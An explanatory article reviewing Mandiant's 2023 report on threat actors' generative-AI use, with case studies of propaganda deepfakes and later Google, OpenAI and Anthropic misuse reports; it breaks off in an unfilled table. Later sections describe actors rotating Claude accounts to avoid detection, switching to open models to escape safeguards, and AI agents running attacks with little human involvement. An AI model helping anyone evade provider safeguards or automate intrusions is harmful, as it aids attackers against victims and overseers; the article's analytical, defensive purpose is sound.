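# Mandiant's August 2023 report on threat actors' use of generative AI

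## What Mandiant reported in August 2023 and how it was received

In *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, which the security firm Mandiant published on 17 August 2023, its researchers Michelle Cantos, Sam Riddell and Alice Revelli examined how far hackers, fraudsters and propagandists had adopted generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. They concluded that covert propaganda campaigns were increasingly using AI-made pictures and video, while people who break into computer systems had barely begun to use AI. They expected both uses to grow.

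Mandiant has been in business since 2004. Much of its work is incident response, which means working out who broke into a client's network, how they did it, and how to get them out. It also sells threat intelligence, which is research on who the attackers are and what they do. Google completed its purchase of the firm in September 2022 and kept the name, according to Google Cloud's *Google Completes Acquisition of Mandiant* (2022). The researchers therefore knew about the break-ins that clients hired Mandiant to investigate, but could watch fake accounts and criminal forums only from the outside. Cantos and colleagues described their evidence as Mandiant's own observations plus public reporting. They cited no records of what anyone had typed into a chatbot, including Google's.

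When Mandiant published its report, ChatGPT had been out for almost nine months, and people had spent the summer discussing what attackers would do with it. Dark Reading's *Cyber Defenders Lead the AI Arms Race for Now* (2023) counted 17 presentations on AI in two days at Black Hat, a large security conference held the week before. Most were about attacks that speakers expected rather than attacks that had happened. As background to the report, CyberScoop's *Online influence operators continue fine-tuning use of AI to deceive their targets* cited the White House's plan to fast-track an executive order on federal agencies' use of AI and the FBI director's July warning of AI-enabled threats, mainly from China. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought many of the current estimates were "speculative and not grounded in observation", according to Mitchell (2023), in *Cyber threat actors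 embracing use of generative AI, especially for info ops*.

### Two kinds of operation

In cybersecurity, a threat actor is any person, group or state agency that carries out hacking, fraud or covert propaganda. Cantos and colleagues reached different conclusions about two things that threat actors do, and several people who wrote about the report conflated them.

An information operation, also called an influence operation, is a coordinated and deceptive attempt to influence an audience, often through fake accounts. An example would be a few hundred invented people on Facebook who all praise the same government. An intrusion operation is an attempt to break into computer systems for spying, theft, extortion or sabotage. Many intrusions begin with social engineering, in which the attacker tricks a person into giving up information, access or money, for example with an email that seems to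 come from the boss. Cantos and colleagues saw little use of AI in intrusions, and what they saw was mostly for social engineering. This is perhaps unsurprising, since social engineering works on people, as propaganda does, and generative AI can produce convincing words and faces.

### What Mandiant had seen, medium by medium

Generated faces came first, made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One makes pictures, the other tries to tell them from photographs, and both improve until the pictures pass as real. A GAN trained on portraits produces realistic headshots of people who do not exist, and a public website, thispersondoesnotexist.com, offered them for free. These headshots are useful to propagandists because a fake account needs a profile photo, and anyone can trace a stolen one with a reverse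 image search. Cantos and colleagues reported "numerous instances" since 2019, from actors aligned with ten countries (Russia, China, Iran, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Cuba, Argentina, Mexico, Ecuador and El Salvador) and from individuals on the forum 4chan. Some operators added filters or retouched the features to hide where the face came from, but one persona in a network supporting the Cuban government used a picture that still carried the website's text box.

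Text-to-image models, such as Midjourney, make pictures from written descriptions, so they can depict events or politicians, while the GANs in these campaigns mostly supplied faces. Cantos and colleagues knew of several cases of their use, including images that DRAGONBRIDGE posted in March 2023, but far fewer than of GAN portraits. DRAGONBRIDGE is Mandiant's and Google's name for a large network of fake accounts, also called Spamouflage, that promotes the Chinese government's interests. Cantos and colleagues still rated text-to-image models the greater danger because they serve more purposes and their output may be harder for both people and detection software to spot.

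Mandiant had seen AI video in information operations since 2021. Some of it came from commercial templates in which a computer-generated presenter reads a script, as in a news broadcast. The rest came from tools that alter existing footage, such as by putting one person's face on another's body. These tools produce deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio of a real person saying or doing something they did not. The best-known example in the report is a March 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, surrendering.

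Cantos and colleagues had observed "little to no use" of AI audio in concerted operations, though 4chan users had made recordings in which public figures seemed to make violent and racist statements. This finding concerns audio on its own, since the presenters in AI videos also speak with synthetic voices.

Cantos and colleagues had seen no operation using a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT, even though writing posts is a large part of what a propaganda network does. They knew of only one instance in which operators mentioned the technology. In February 2023, DRAGONBRIDGE accounts accused ChatGPT of holding China and the United States to different standards over shooting down civilian aircraft. The failure to find LLM use deserves less weight than the findings on audio and pictures, because Mandiant was watching from outside and could easily have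 missed generated text. GAN portraits have telltale flaws, and a watermark or text box sometimes reveals that a picture was generated, but a competent paragraph from an LLM looks like one written by a person.

The evidence on intrusions was more varied. Mandiant had noted criminals using manipulated voice and video in business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment sent. It had also noted North Korean spies using manipulated images to get past identity checks, and unnamed actors using voice changers on Israeli soldiers. There were also signs of interest in LLMs. APT43, a North Korean espionage group, had apparently logged on to public LLM tools, for a purpose Mandiant could not establish, and between January and March 2023 sellers on underground forums advertised LLM services, access and LLM-written code. Cantos and colleagues took other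 items from the press, including WormGPT, a chatbot built for criminals, and a Canadian couple who lost $21,000 to a caller using an AI imitation of their son's voice. They also included demonstrations, such as a tool researchers showed at Black Hat in 2016 that picked out valuable targets on Twitter and wrote bait for them from their old tweets. No item on the list describes a break-in where AI did the technical work, and the forum advertisements are weak evidence that anyone used what was for sale.

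### The forecasts

Cantos and colleagues thought AI would help propagandists in two ways. It would let a small team produce more and better content, including articles, political cartoons and the harmless filler posts that make an invented person look real, even in languages its members speak badly. It would also produce very lifelike fakes, which they said "may" persuade people better than the older, cruder kind. They hedged the claim about persuasion but not the one about scale and quality. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), writing for the social media analytics firm Graphika in *Cheap Tricks*, found that speed and scale did increase.

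Mandiant compared AI's potential effect on malicious operations generally to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that security testers use, with permission, to find weak points in a client's network by attacking it. The toolkits package attacks that once took an expert to write, so that moderately skilled people can launch them, and criminals have long abused them. The comparison is fairly modest, because it implies that AI lets more people do what experts could already do, without implying that it creates new kinds of attack. In 2023 Mandiant used it to illustrate what AI might do for actors with limited resources and capabilities. Google used it again in January 2025, in a passage that SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted, but this time to illustrate what AI did for skilled actors, and described AI as a learning aid for less skilled ones.

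The specific forecasts were these.

| Subject | What Cantos and colleagues forecast | How firmly, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Generative tools speed up the adoption of AI in both information and intrusion operations | "anticipate"; no date |
| Images and video | Of all the media, these are the likeliest to appear in information operations | "most likely"; near term |
| Text-to-image models | Use in information operations rises | "anticipate"; over time |
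| Video impersonating real people | Use rises as the technology improves | "expect"; no date |
| LLM text in information operations | Operators adopt it rapidly | "could"; no date |
| Malware | Threat actors make more use of LLMs to develop it | "anticipates"; no date |
| Adoption overall | It stays limited | "may remain so in the near term" |

Mandiant did not forecast how much threat actors would use AI-generated audio, beyond noting that they could clone voices to make inflammatory recordings or fake public announcements.

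None of these forecasts comes with a probability, and Cantos and colleagues did not define "near term". The final row is hardly a forecast, because saying that use may stay limited allows that it may not. It is also compatible with every row above it, since use can double and still be small. At the end of 2024, a reader could have called the report right after almost any turn of events. The forecasts about direction and order have more content, above all the one that pictures and video would lead. On when the limited period ended, Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) dated the move from experiment to "full operationalization" to 2025. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google unit that now publishes this research and draws on Mandiant's work, described use on an industrial scale.

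### The press, and what Sandra Joyce added

Press coverage of the report differed in emphasis. Siddiqui (2023), writing for Reuters in *AI use rising in influence campaigns online, but impact limited*, reported both the growth in AI use and its small effect. CyberScoop described AI use as limited but "growing and maturing in key ways". Dark Reading opened by saying that defenders were winning. ITPro's *Mandiant says generative AI will empower new breed of information operations* was mostly about future attacks.

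Some of this spread came from interviews that Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Mandiant Intelligence, gave to Reuters and Dark Reading. Her most quotable remarks are not in the report. She told Dark Reading that AI had not played "even a minor role, as far as we know" in the incidents Mandiant had responded to, and she told Reuters much the same. She also told Reuters that DRAGONBRIDGE had spread to 30 platforms and 10 languages since 2019, but that such campaigns had had "not a lot of wins". She was "very confident" that the problem would grow. The claim that defenders were ahead also came from Joyce, who gave examples from Mandiant's own work, such as using AI to analyse suspicious scripts and to write the rules that recognise malware.

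Her claim about incidents is strong but narrow, because incident response covers only the cases clients bring to Mandiant. It is therefore compatible with Cantos and colleagues' observation that fraudsters were using doctored voices and video. A company tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money may well call its bank and the police instead of Mandiant. An investigator who finds the fraudulent email that started a break-in also has no sure way to tell whether an LLM wrote it, so "as far as we know" is a large qualification.

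The report contains very little about impact. Cantos and colleagues wrote that DRAGONBRIDGE's AI images of March 2023 drew no significant engagement (views, likes, shares and comments), as was usual for that network, but gave no figures. They also called effective operational use of AI limited, without saying how they judged effectiveness. The second half of the Reuters headline is therefore based far more on Joyce's comments than on the report.

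Some coverage also contained clear errors. CyberScoop opened by saying that hackers and cybercrime groups were increasingly generating images and video, but Cantos and colleagues had reported this about information operations. Siddiqui applied the "near term" forecast only to intrusions, although the original sentence covers threat actors in general. Mott (2023), in *Changelog*, a newsletter from the security company Synack, wrote that AI had "proven ineffective" in intrusions, but Cantos and colleagues had called its adoption limited, which does not mean that it failed when used.

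### Criticism and citations

The blogger Stephen Arnold published the one sustained attack a day later, in ArnoldIT's *Google Mandiant on Influence Campaigns* (2023). He was responding to the Reuters story and did not quote the report. He asked why it had appeared in the dead of summer, what method had shown the campaigns to be ineffective, and what data showed that the problem would grow. He suspected the report was a public relations exercise.

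His question about method was a good one, though it was really for Joyce. The same complaint applies to what Cantos and colleagues did publish. They gave no count of campaigns, with or without AI, so readers can't tell how many "numerous instances" since 2019 means. Nor can readers work out a share or a trend without knowing how many operations Mandiant was tracking each year. "Increasingly" is the judgement of people who had seen the files, and everyone else has to take it on trust. Cantos and colleagues gave sensible reasons for their forecasts (the tools were public, easy to use and improving), but no data series to support them.

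The charge that the report was public relations is partly right. It closes with a note saying that defenders have a chance to outpace attackers, partly by adopting generative AI themselves, and pointing readers to an account of how Mandiant's staff use the technology and to Google's framework for securing AI systems. Google also offered its own chatbot, Bard, and had reason to welcome the news that criminals were making little use of generative AI. But security firms tend to sell more by alarming customers than by reassuring them, and a report with "limited" in its title is unlikely to alarm them. The report came out a week after the Black Hat security conference, so its timing needs no special explanation.

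Arnold also argued that if manipulative campaigns do not work, then neither does Google's advertising. The comparison fails because an advertiser pays to reach a chosen audience, and a network of fake accounts that real people do not follow has no such audience.

Little other criticism followed. The closest thing to contrary evidence in the coverage was a figure ITPro cited from the security firm Darktrace, whose researchers saw "novel social engineering" rise by 135% in the first two months of 2023 as attackers adopted LLMs. If LLMs caused that rise, their use in fraudulent email was already well beyond limited by August, but a count of unusual messages does not show whether LLMs wrote them.

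Researchers and officials cited the report, mostly in passing. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) and *Is Generative AI the Next Tactical Cyber Weapon For Threat Actors?* (2024) include it in their reference lists. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, cited Mandiant's work in an endnote to *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2023). It cited the work for one example, the AI images of American leaders from March 2023, and not for the conclusion that threat actors' use of generative AI was limited. The agency made its own forecast that AI-made content about national elections would "almost certainly" increase within two years, a phrase it defined in a chart as a probability of 90 to 99 percent.

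## The campaigns the report relied on

Mandiant published no totals, so its conclusions depend on the strength of the cases it named. Cantos and colleagues listed about a dozen, ranging from a profile photo to a fake presidential surrender. A platform, another research firm or the press has separately described several of them, sometimes in more detail than Mandiant and sometimes more cautiously.

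### Generated faces

The pro-Cuban persona is the clearest case on the list because its photo still has the text box of the website that made it. The text box doesn't show who ran the account. Cantos and colleagues described the network as "pro-Cuban government" and its operators as "aligned with" Cuba, which indicates whose side the accounts took. They did not say that Cuban officials were behind the network, or how many people saw it.

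*Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023), Meta's review of the second quarter of that year, also described a Turkish network of 60 Facebook accounts and 37 Pages. Some of the fake accounts had profile photos that were probably GAN portraits. Meta linked the network to four social media agencies. About 1.3 million accounts followed at least one of its Pages, but the network had also spent about $667,000 on Facebook ads and built its own brands and logos, so the photos probably explain little of that following. Turkey is not among the ten countries on Mandiant's list, which suggests that the practice was more widespread than Mandiant had observed.

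Many operators did not use GAN-generated profile pictures, though. Recorded Future's *Empire Dragon Accelerates Covert Information Operations, Converges with Russian Narratives* (2023) covers a pro-Chinese network that overlaps with DRAGONBRIDGE. Most of its accounts had the platform's default profile picture or a nondescript image. Many others had stolen photos, usually of women, which the researchers could trace. Operators can leave even a free and easy tool like a GAN website unused for years if they have no reason to care whether anyone believes the accounts are real.

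### DRAGONBRIDGE

Mandiant first told customers about this network in June 2019. Serabian and Foster (2021) report in *Pro-PRC Influence Campaign Expands to Dozens of Social Media Platforms* that it then consisted of hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube that attacked the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. By September 2021 they had found it on dozens of platforms in at least seven languages, and its operators had tried to get people to join street protests in the United States. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* calls it the most prolific influence operator the company tracked, but describes most of its output as low-quality filler with no political message.

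Mandiant called the campaign "pro-PRC", which described its content. Meta went further twelve days after Mandiant's report, when Rosen (2023) announced in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* that Meta had removed thousands of accounts and Pages, tied them to a single operation, and linked that operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Nimmo and colleagues reported, as part of the evidence, that clusters of accounts hundreds of miles apart in China used the same proxy servers. Each cluster posted on a shift schedule, with bursts in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, and breaks for lunch and supper.

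That is good evidence of paid staff in China, but office hours do not show that the staff were police. The broadcaster Michigan Public (2023) noted that Meta gave no further details of how it had made the link to the government. Recorded Future found the same working day, with activity falling by nearly half at weekends. Its researchers also found that the accounts once posted a French version of an article six days before a newspaper directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee printed the Chinese text, so somebody in the network apparently had the article early.

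Two further pieces of evidence point to the Chinese police. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with running thousands of fake personas from a building in Beijing. The themes are much like DRAGONBRIDGE's, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* does not name the campaign, and the charges are allegations against people who remain at large. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish reports on covert operations. One report mentioned a website that published dissidents' personal details and that the user called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". A site that OpenAI connected to the campaign in 2024 uses the same phrase as its logo. The link to the police now looks likely,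 although Meta and OpenAI have each published only part of what they know.

Up to August 2023, the campaign's record on AI consisted of some pictures, some newsreaders and a complaint. The pictures, from March 2023, portrayed American leaders negatively. Cantos and colleagues traced one of them to Eliot Higgins, the journalist who founded the investigative group Bellingcat. Higgins had made it with Midjourney and said so on Twitter, apparently to demonstrate what the tool could do. An operator in the campaign only had to repost it, as propagandists have long done with other people's photographs. Mandiant's caption comparing Higgins's picture with the campaign's tweet calls the tweet "suspected" DRAGONBRIDGE, a hedge missing from the main text. Cantos and colleagues did not say where the other pictures came from. The episode therefore shows that the campaign was willing to post AI images,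 but is much weaker evidence that it made them.

In late 2022, researchers at Graphika found two videos branded "Wolf News", each one and a half to three minutes long, in which a man and a woman at a news desk promoted the Chinese government's positions in English. One accused Washington of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence. The other praised cooperation between China and the United States. According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* (2023), the researchers at first thought the presenters were hired actors. They then used a reverse image search and found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. Both were stock characters, "Jason" and "Anna", offered by Synthesia, a London company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month.

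Synthesia said on its website that it screened all content and did not tolerate political material, so either the screening failed or the scripts passed as non-political. The company did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023). The scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, and no video got more than 300 views. Graphika had never seen a state-aligned operation use footage of invented people. Within weeks, it saw unidentified actors use the same tools to target audiences in Burkina Faso.

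Cantos and colleagues added a second example, a short news-style video they had reported to customers in May 2023. They said its presenter was "likely" made on the self-service platform of another company, D-ID. If they were right, the campaign had tried at least two suppliers within about half a year. That is a better sign of interest in the technology than the borrowed picture, and the report's strongest evidence that a state-aligned propagandist was buying generative AI as a production tool.

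In February 2023, the month an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, DRAGONBRIDGE accounts complained that ChatGPT had double standards. They cited an exchange in which the chatbot supposedly said that China would not be allowed to shoot down civilian aircraft over its own territory, including American civilian balloons. Cantos and colleagues called the exchange "purported". If it was genuine, someone had typed a question into ChatGPT, though not necessarily anyone in the campaign. Either way, the posts were about an LLM, but nothing suggests that an LLM wrote them.

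### The Zelensky deepfake

On 2 March 2022, within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might use a deepfake to claim that Zelensky had surrendered, as The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* recounts. Such a video, about a minute long, appeared on 16 March. In it, a fake Zelensky stood at a podium, addressed the country's "defenders", said that being president had not been easy, announced that the war effort had failed, and told people to lay down their arms and return to their families. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes down deep fake video of Ukrainian president* (2022) gives the opening of the speech.

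Hackers put the video on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid, and ran a text version of the message along the bottom of the screen on the television channel Ukraine 24. The Quint reported that the video also went out on air, but Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reproduces a statement from the channel that mentions only the running text and the website. People then shared the clip on Facebook and YouTube. Mandiant classed the case under information operations, but it depended on breaking into at least one news organisation, and no one has reported that AI was used in the break-in.

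The fake lasted less than a day. Zelensky answered on 16 March with his own video, saying that Ukrainians were at home, defending their country, and would not lay down any arms, according to a defence ministry tweet quoted in International Business Times' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia*. *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president* (Sankaran, 2022) reports that he also told the Russian forces to give up. Meta's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, announced the same day that the company had removed the clip under its manipulated media rules and alerted other platforms.

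The video was also badly made. Fortune (2022) described a familiar head crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told the magazine that the video failed because it was unconvincing and because Zelensky could reply fast. He warned against assuming that later fakes would be as poor. His explanation is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from this case how much each factor mattered. The public had been warned, the fake was poor, broadcasters around the world wanted to hear from Zelensky, and the platforms acted within hours. The video's failure therefore doesn't show what would happen with a better fake of a less famous person, released without any warning to the public.

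Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", which in March 2022 could only mean Russians. Cantos and colleagues attributed the video to "an information operation" and named no sponsor. Russia was the obvious beneficiary and was likely involved, but they claimed no more than their published evidence supported.

### Face swaps in 2021

Two older cases involved AI-manipulated videos of politicians. Cantos and colleagues wrote that in June 2021, Telegram channels or accounts tied to Ghostwriter, a campaign linked to Belarus, published clips that put politicians into film scenes or made them appear to sing. At least one post had the watermark of Reface, a phone app for swapping faces. In April 2021, social media accounts promoted a video in which a candidate for governor in Mexico seemed to be taking drugs. Mandiant judged that someone had used AI to put the candidate's face into a scene from a film. It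 named neither the candidate nor the people behind the accounts, and reported no effect from either case.

Both videos are fair examples of AI in propaganda. The Mexican one could deceive a viewer who did not recognise the scene, but nobody is likely to believe that a politician burst into song in a well-known film. That clip works as mockery, if it works at all. By counting both as AI-manipulated video, Mandiant made the category look more like a record of deception than it was. The state-linked campaign also left a phone app's watermark on its output, which suggests it had not invested much in the technology.

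### The Pentagon picture

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke rising beside a large building spread on Twitter with the claim of an explosion near the Pentagon. It had first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted material about the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The Russian state outlet RT, the finance site ZeroHedge and a verified account called Bloomberg Feed, which was not connected to the news company Bloomberg, shared it. RT had more than three million Twitter followers, according to Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*.

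Shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was down about 0.3%. It recovered quickly once officials said that nothing had happened. The timing makes a connection to the false report probable, though Snopes wrote only that the picture "may have" caused the dip, and cited a fall of 0.26% four minutes after one prominent user's tweet. Even if the false report moved the market, traders or their software might have sold because of the words alone, not the picture. Bloomberg Feed's post announced a "large explosion" in the style of a breaking news alert, according to NBC Palm Springs' *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023).

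Whether AI made the picture is also less certain than Mandiant implied. Cantos and colleagues called it AI-generated without qualification, while Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) cites experts who thought AI had probably made it. Nick Waters, a Bellingcat researcher, pointed to a fence that merged into the crowd barriers and to the absence of any other photo or witness. Together, these are strong evidence that the picture was fake and fairly strong evidence that an image generator made it.

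The larger problem is that nobody has shown who made the picture or why. RT and ZeroHedge deleted their tweets, but outlets do that both when they have been fooled and when they are caught spreading something they knew was false. Without a known author, there is no evidence of coordination, which is part of what makes something an information operation. The case shows that an image probably made with AI could briefly fool people and perhaps cost some of them money, but it is weak evidence about threat actors. This is awkward for the report because the case had the most measurable effect of any it cites, yet has the least connection to a known campaign.

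### Fraud and espionage

Mandiant's examples outside propaganda are even weaker. APT43, the North Korean espionage group, had apparently logged on to LLM tools, but that means little by itself. Using a chatbot was ordinary for office workers by mid-2023, and a spy might have wanted one for translation or for nothing in particular. Cantos and colleagues also cited press reports that described WormGPT as a tool for writing fraudulent emails and malware. Those reports can establish that the product existed, but a count of victims would be needed to show that it worked.

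The voice-cloning fraud on the Canadian couple at least has victims and a known loss. According to press reports, the caller also posed as the son's lawyer and claimed the son had killed a diplomat in a car accident. Fraudsters told parents and grandparents such stories long before voice cloning, so even if cloning were confirmed, it would be unclear how much the cloned voice helped persuade the couple.

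### What sightings can show

A sighting shows that someone used generative AI in this way at least once. Estimating how common the practice was would require the missing count of campaigns and the share of cases that observers would have caught. The growing list of sightings since 2019 probably reflects growing use, given how cheap the tools had become, but steady use with more people looking could also explain it.

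Careless operators are more likely to be caught. One left a text box on a profile photo, and another left an app's watermark on a video. Graphika identified the Wolf News presenters because they were stock avatars that other customers had already used in advertisements. If the campaign had paid for a custom avatar, the researchers might have kept believing that the presenters were hired actors.

LLM text rarely shows even that much sign of its origin, so "not yet observed" is weaker evidence of absence for text than for AI presenters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a network is using AI presenters, and that she would notice them 90% of the time. If she looks and sees none, she should lower her estimate to about 9%. If she also starts at 50% for LLM text but would notice it only 10% of the time, seeing none should lower her estimate only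 to about 47%.

Some evidence suggests that DRAGONBRIDGE, at least, was not relying on LLMs. Nimmo and colleagues found hundreds of accounts posting the same supposedly personal comment word for word, occasionally with a serial number attached, as if someone had pasted it from a numbered list. An LLM could have reworded each copy in seconds. The researchers also found misspelled names and captions that looked like unchecked machine translation, and Recorded Future saw machine-translated text too. These flaws are stronger evidence than a failure to spot AI, because they are what we would expect from people writing without it.

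The evidence from these campaigns is limited. The ten operations that Recorded Future examined ran from early 2021, so much of the text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Investigators also find these networks partly by looking for copied text. Recorded Future's map of the network, for example, linked accounts that had posted identical words. Accounts whose operators used an LLM to vary every post would have been harder to link to the rest, and so less likely to appear in anyone's sample. Platforms also remove evidence before outsiders can study it. OpenAI called the public traces of one later Chinese operation "likely incomplete" because, according to the ChatGPT user, platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts within days.

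## What later company records show about the use of AI

An AI company can check whether its model wrote a post by looking up the request. When someone asks a chatbot for 50 tweets that sound like ordinary Kenyans, the company has both the instructions and the tweets, even if readers can't tell that a machine wrote them. Cantos and colleagues had no such records in August 2023. OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models about half a year later, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Google and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, were doing the same by early 2025.

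These records also have gaps. A company sees only its own users' requests, and OpenAI noted that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. They can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can see what they do with it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models of this kind. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen actors switch to open models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. A company's records could therefore show a fall in misuse when the misuse had only moved elsewhere.

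A company also has to notice an account before it can report on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection. Once text leaves the chatbot, the company knows little more than anyone else about what happens to it. Anthropic acknowledged that it loses sight of an influence operation when the operation goes live. It also said it chose its most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any practice is. Like Mandiant's report, Anthropic's gives no total count of campaigns.

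### Google's reports

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers the use of Google's chatbot, Gemini, during 2024. It has separate chapters on hackers backed by Iran, China, North Korea and Russia, and on influence operators linked to Iran, China and Russia. The Iran-linked influence operators were the heaviest users. In August 2023, Mandiant had not seen any information operation using an LLM. The operators may have started using LLMs after that, or some may already have been using them, and records from 2024 cannot show which.

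At that stage, threat actors mostly used AI to save time. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were now deploying AI-enabled malware in live operations. Sandra Joyce, who had said in 2023 that AI played no known part in the incidents Mandiant handled, was a little more cautious, writing in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. As of February 2026, the group had still not seen state-backed hackers or influence operators gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

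The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Criminals had planned to use this one against many victims at once, and Google thought it might have stopped them by finding the exploit first.

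Google's researchers had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped, but they did not think it was Gemini. They based this on the code, which included an invented severity score and the textbook-style explanations that LLMs tend to write. The May report's most striking finding was therefore a sighting, like Mandiant's in 2023, and it depended on the criminals leaving those traces in the code.

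The influence operators in the same report used AI in more ordinary ways, for research, writing, translation and coding. Operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia produced political satire and other material, some of it for printed posters. Google wrote that none of this had given them a breakthrough and that it had not found the generated content in circulation.

Google's failure to find Gemini's output is weak evidence that propagandists were leaving generated text unpublished. The operators may never have published the material, but they may also have published it where Google was not looking, or edited it until nobody could match it to the original. By contrast, Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was identical to text Claude had written, and OpenAI found its models' comments and cartoons on X.

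Google found suspected AI audio from Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that has long made fake videos in the style of well-known news organisations. It found the audio by monitoring the internet rather than through Gemini's records. In the cases Google described, the operators seem to have taken a journalist's genuine report and added a montage with a false message, spoken in what sounded like the same journalist's voice. Google inferred from the close match that they had probably cloned the voice with AI.

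In 2023, Mandiant had seen almost no AI audio in influence operations. In May 2026, Google said the two main advances it had seen among influence operators were their growing use of AI narration on contentious political topics and their improved ability to build software for their own work.

### Google on autonomous attacks

The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". According to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals*, attackers had gone beyond asking a chatbot for help and were building AI into several stages of an attack. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, presents attackers with fewer resources as the main beneficiaries. Mandiant made a similar point in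 2023 when it compared AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, though "nation-state-level reach" is much more than those toolkits gave anyone.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in the subtitle of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what Google considered the first such attack. The tools worked without help but left conspicuous traces because they gave up stealth for speed.

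An attack described as "fully automated" may still involve a person. Mancini (2026), in an article for The Hill headlined *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, quoted Google as saying that attackers now did some of this work "all without human involvement". But Mancini also described the level that Google said the threat had reached, "Stage 5", as one where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. These statements are compatible if the human orders the attack, starts the AI and then leaves it to work.

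John Hultquist, now the group's chief analyst, said the attacks exploited problems that organisations had failed to fix, much faster and on a larger scale than before, but did not use "groundbreaking methods". He said defenders would have to adopt AI agents too or risk falling behind. In 2023 he had complained that many estimates of the threat were speculative, so his change of tone carries some weight. But the statement also promoted Google's AI security products, so Stephen Arnold's suspicion of public relations applies more strongly here than it did in 2023.

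### OpenAI and Anthropic on influence operations

OpenAI and Anthropic published more detail about propagandists. Both use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spread. Category One covers material that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover material that spreads to more platforms, into the news media and beyond.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian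 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Bot Mutiny also reported that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, a higher rating than any operation it had disrupted before.

The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, but much of what the institute published seems to have been original research by its unwitting employees, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operation's spread is therefore weak evidence that AI-made propaganda appeals to readers.

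Those reports to superiors are useful to investigators but hard to trust, because staff have reason to exaggerate. The operators claimed, for example, that one of their stories had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI checked the campaigns they mentioned and found that those that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

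Anthropic's September report covers nine influence cases among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Target | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Main uses of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
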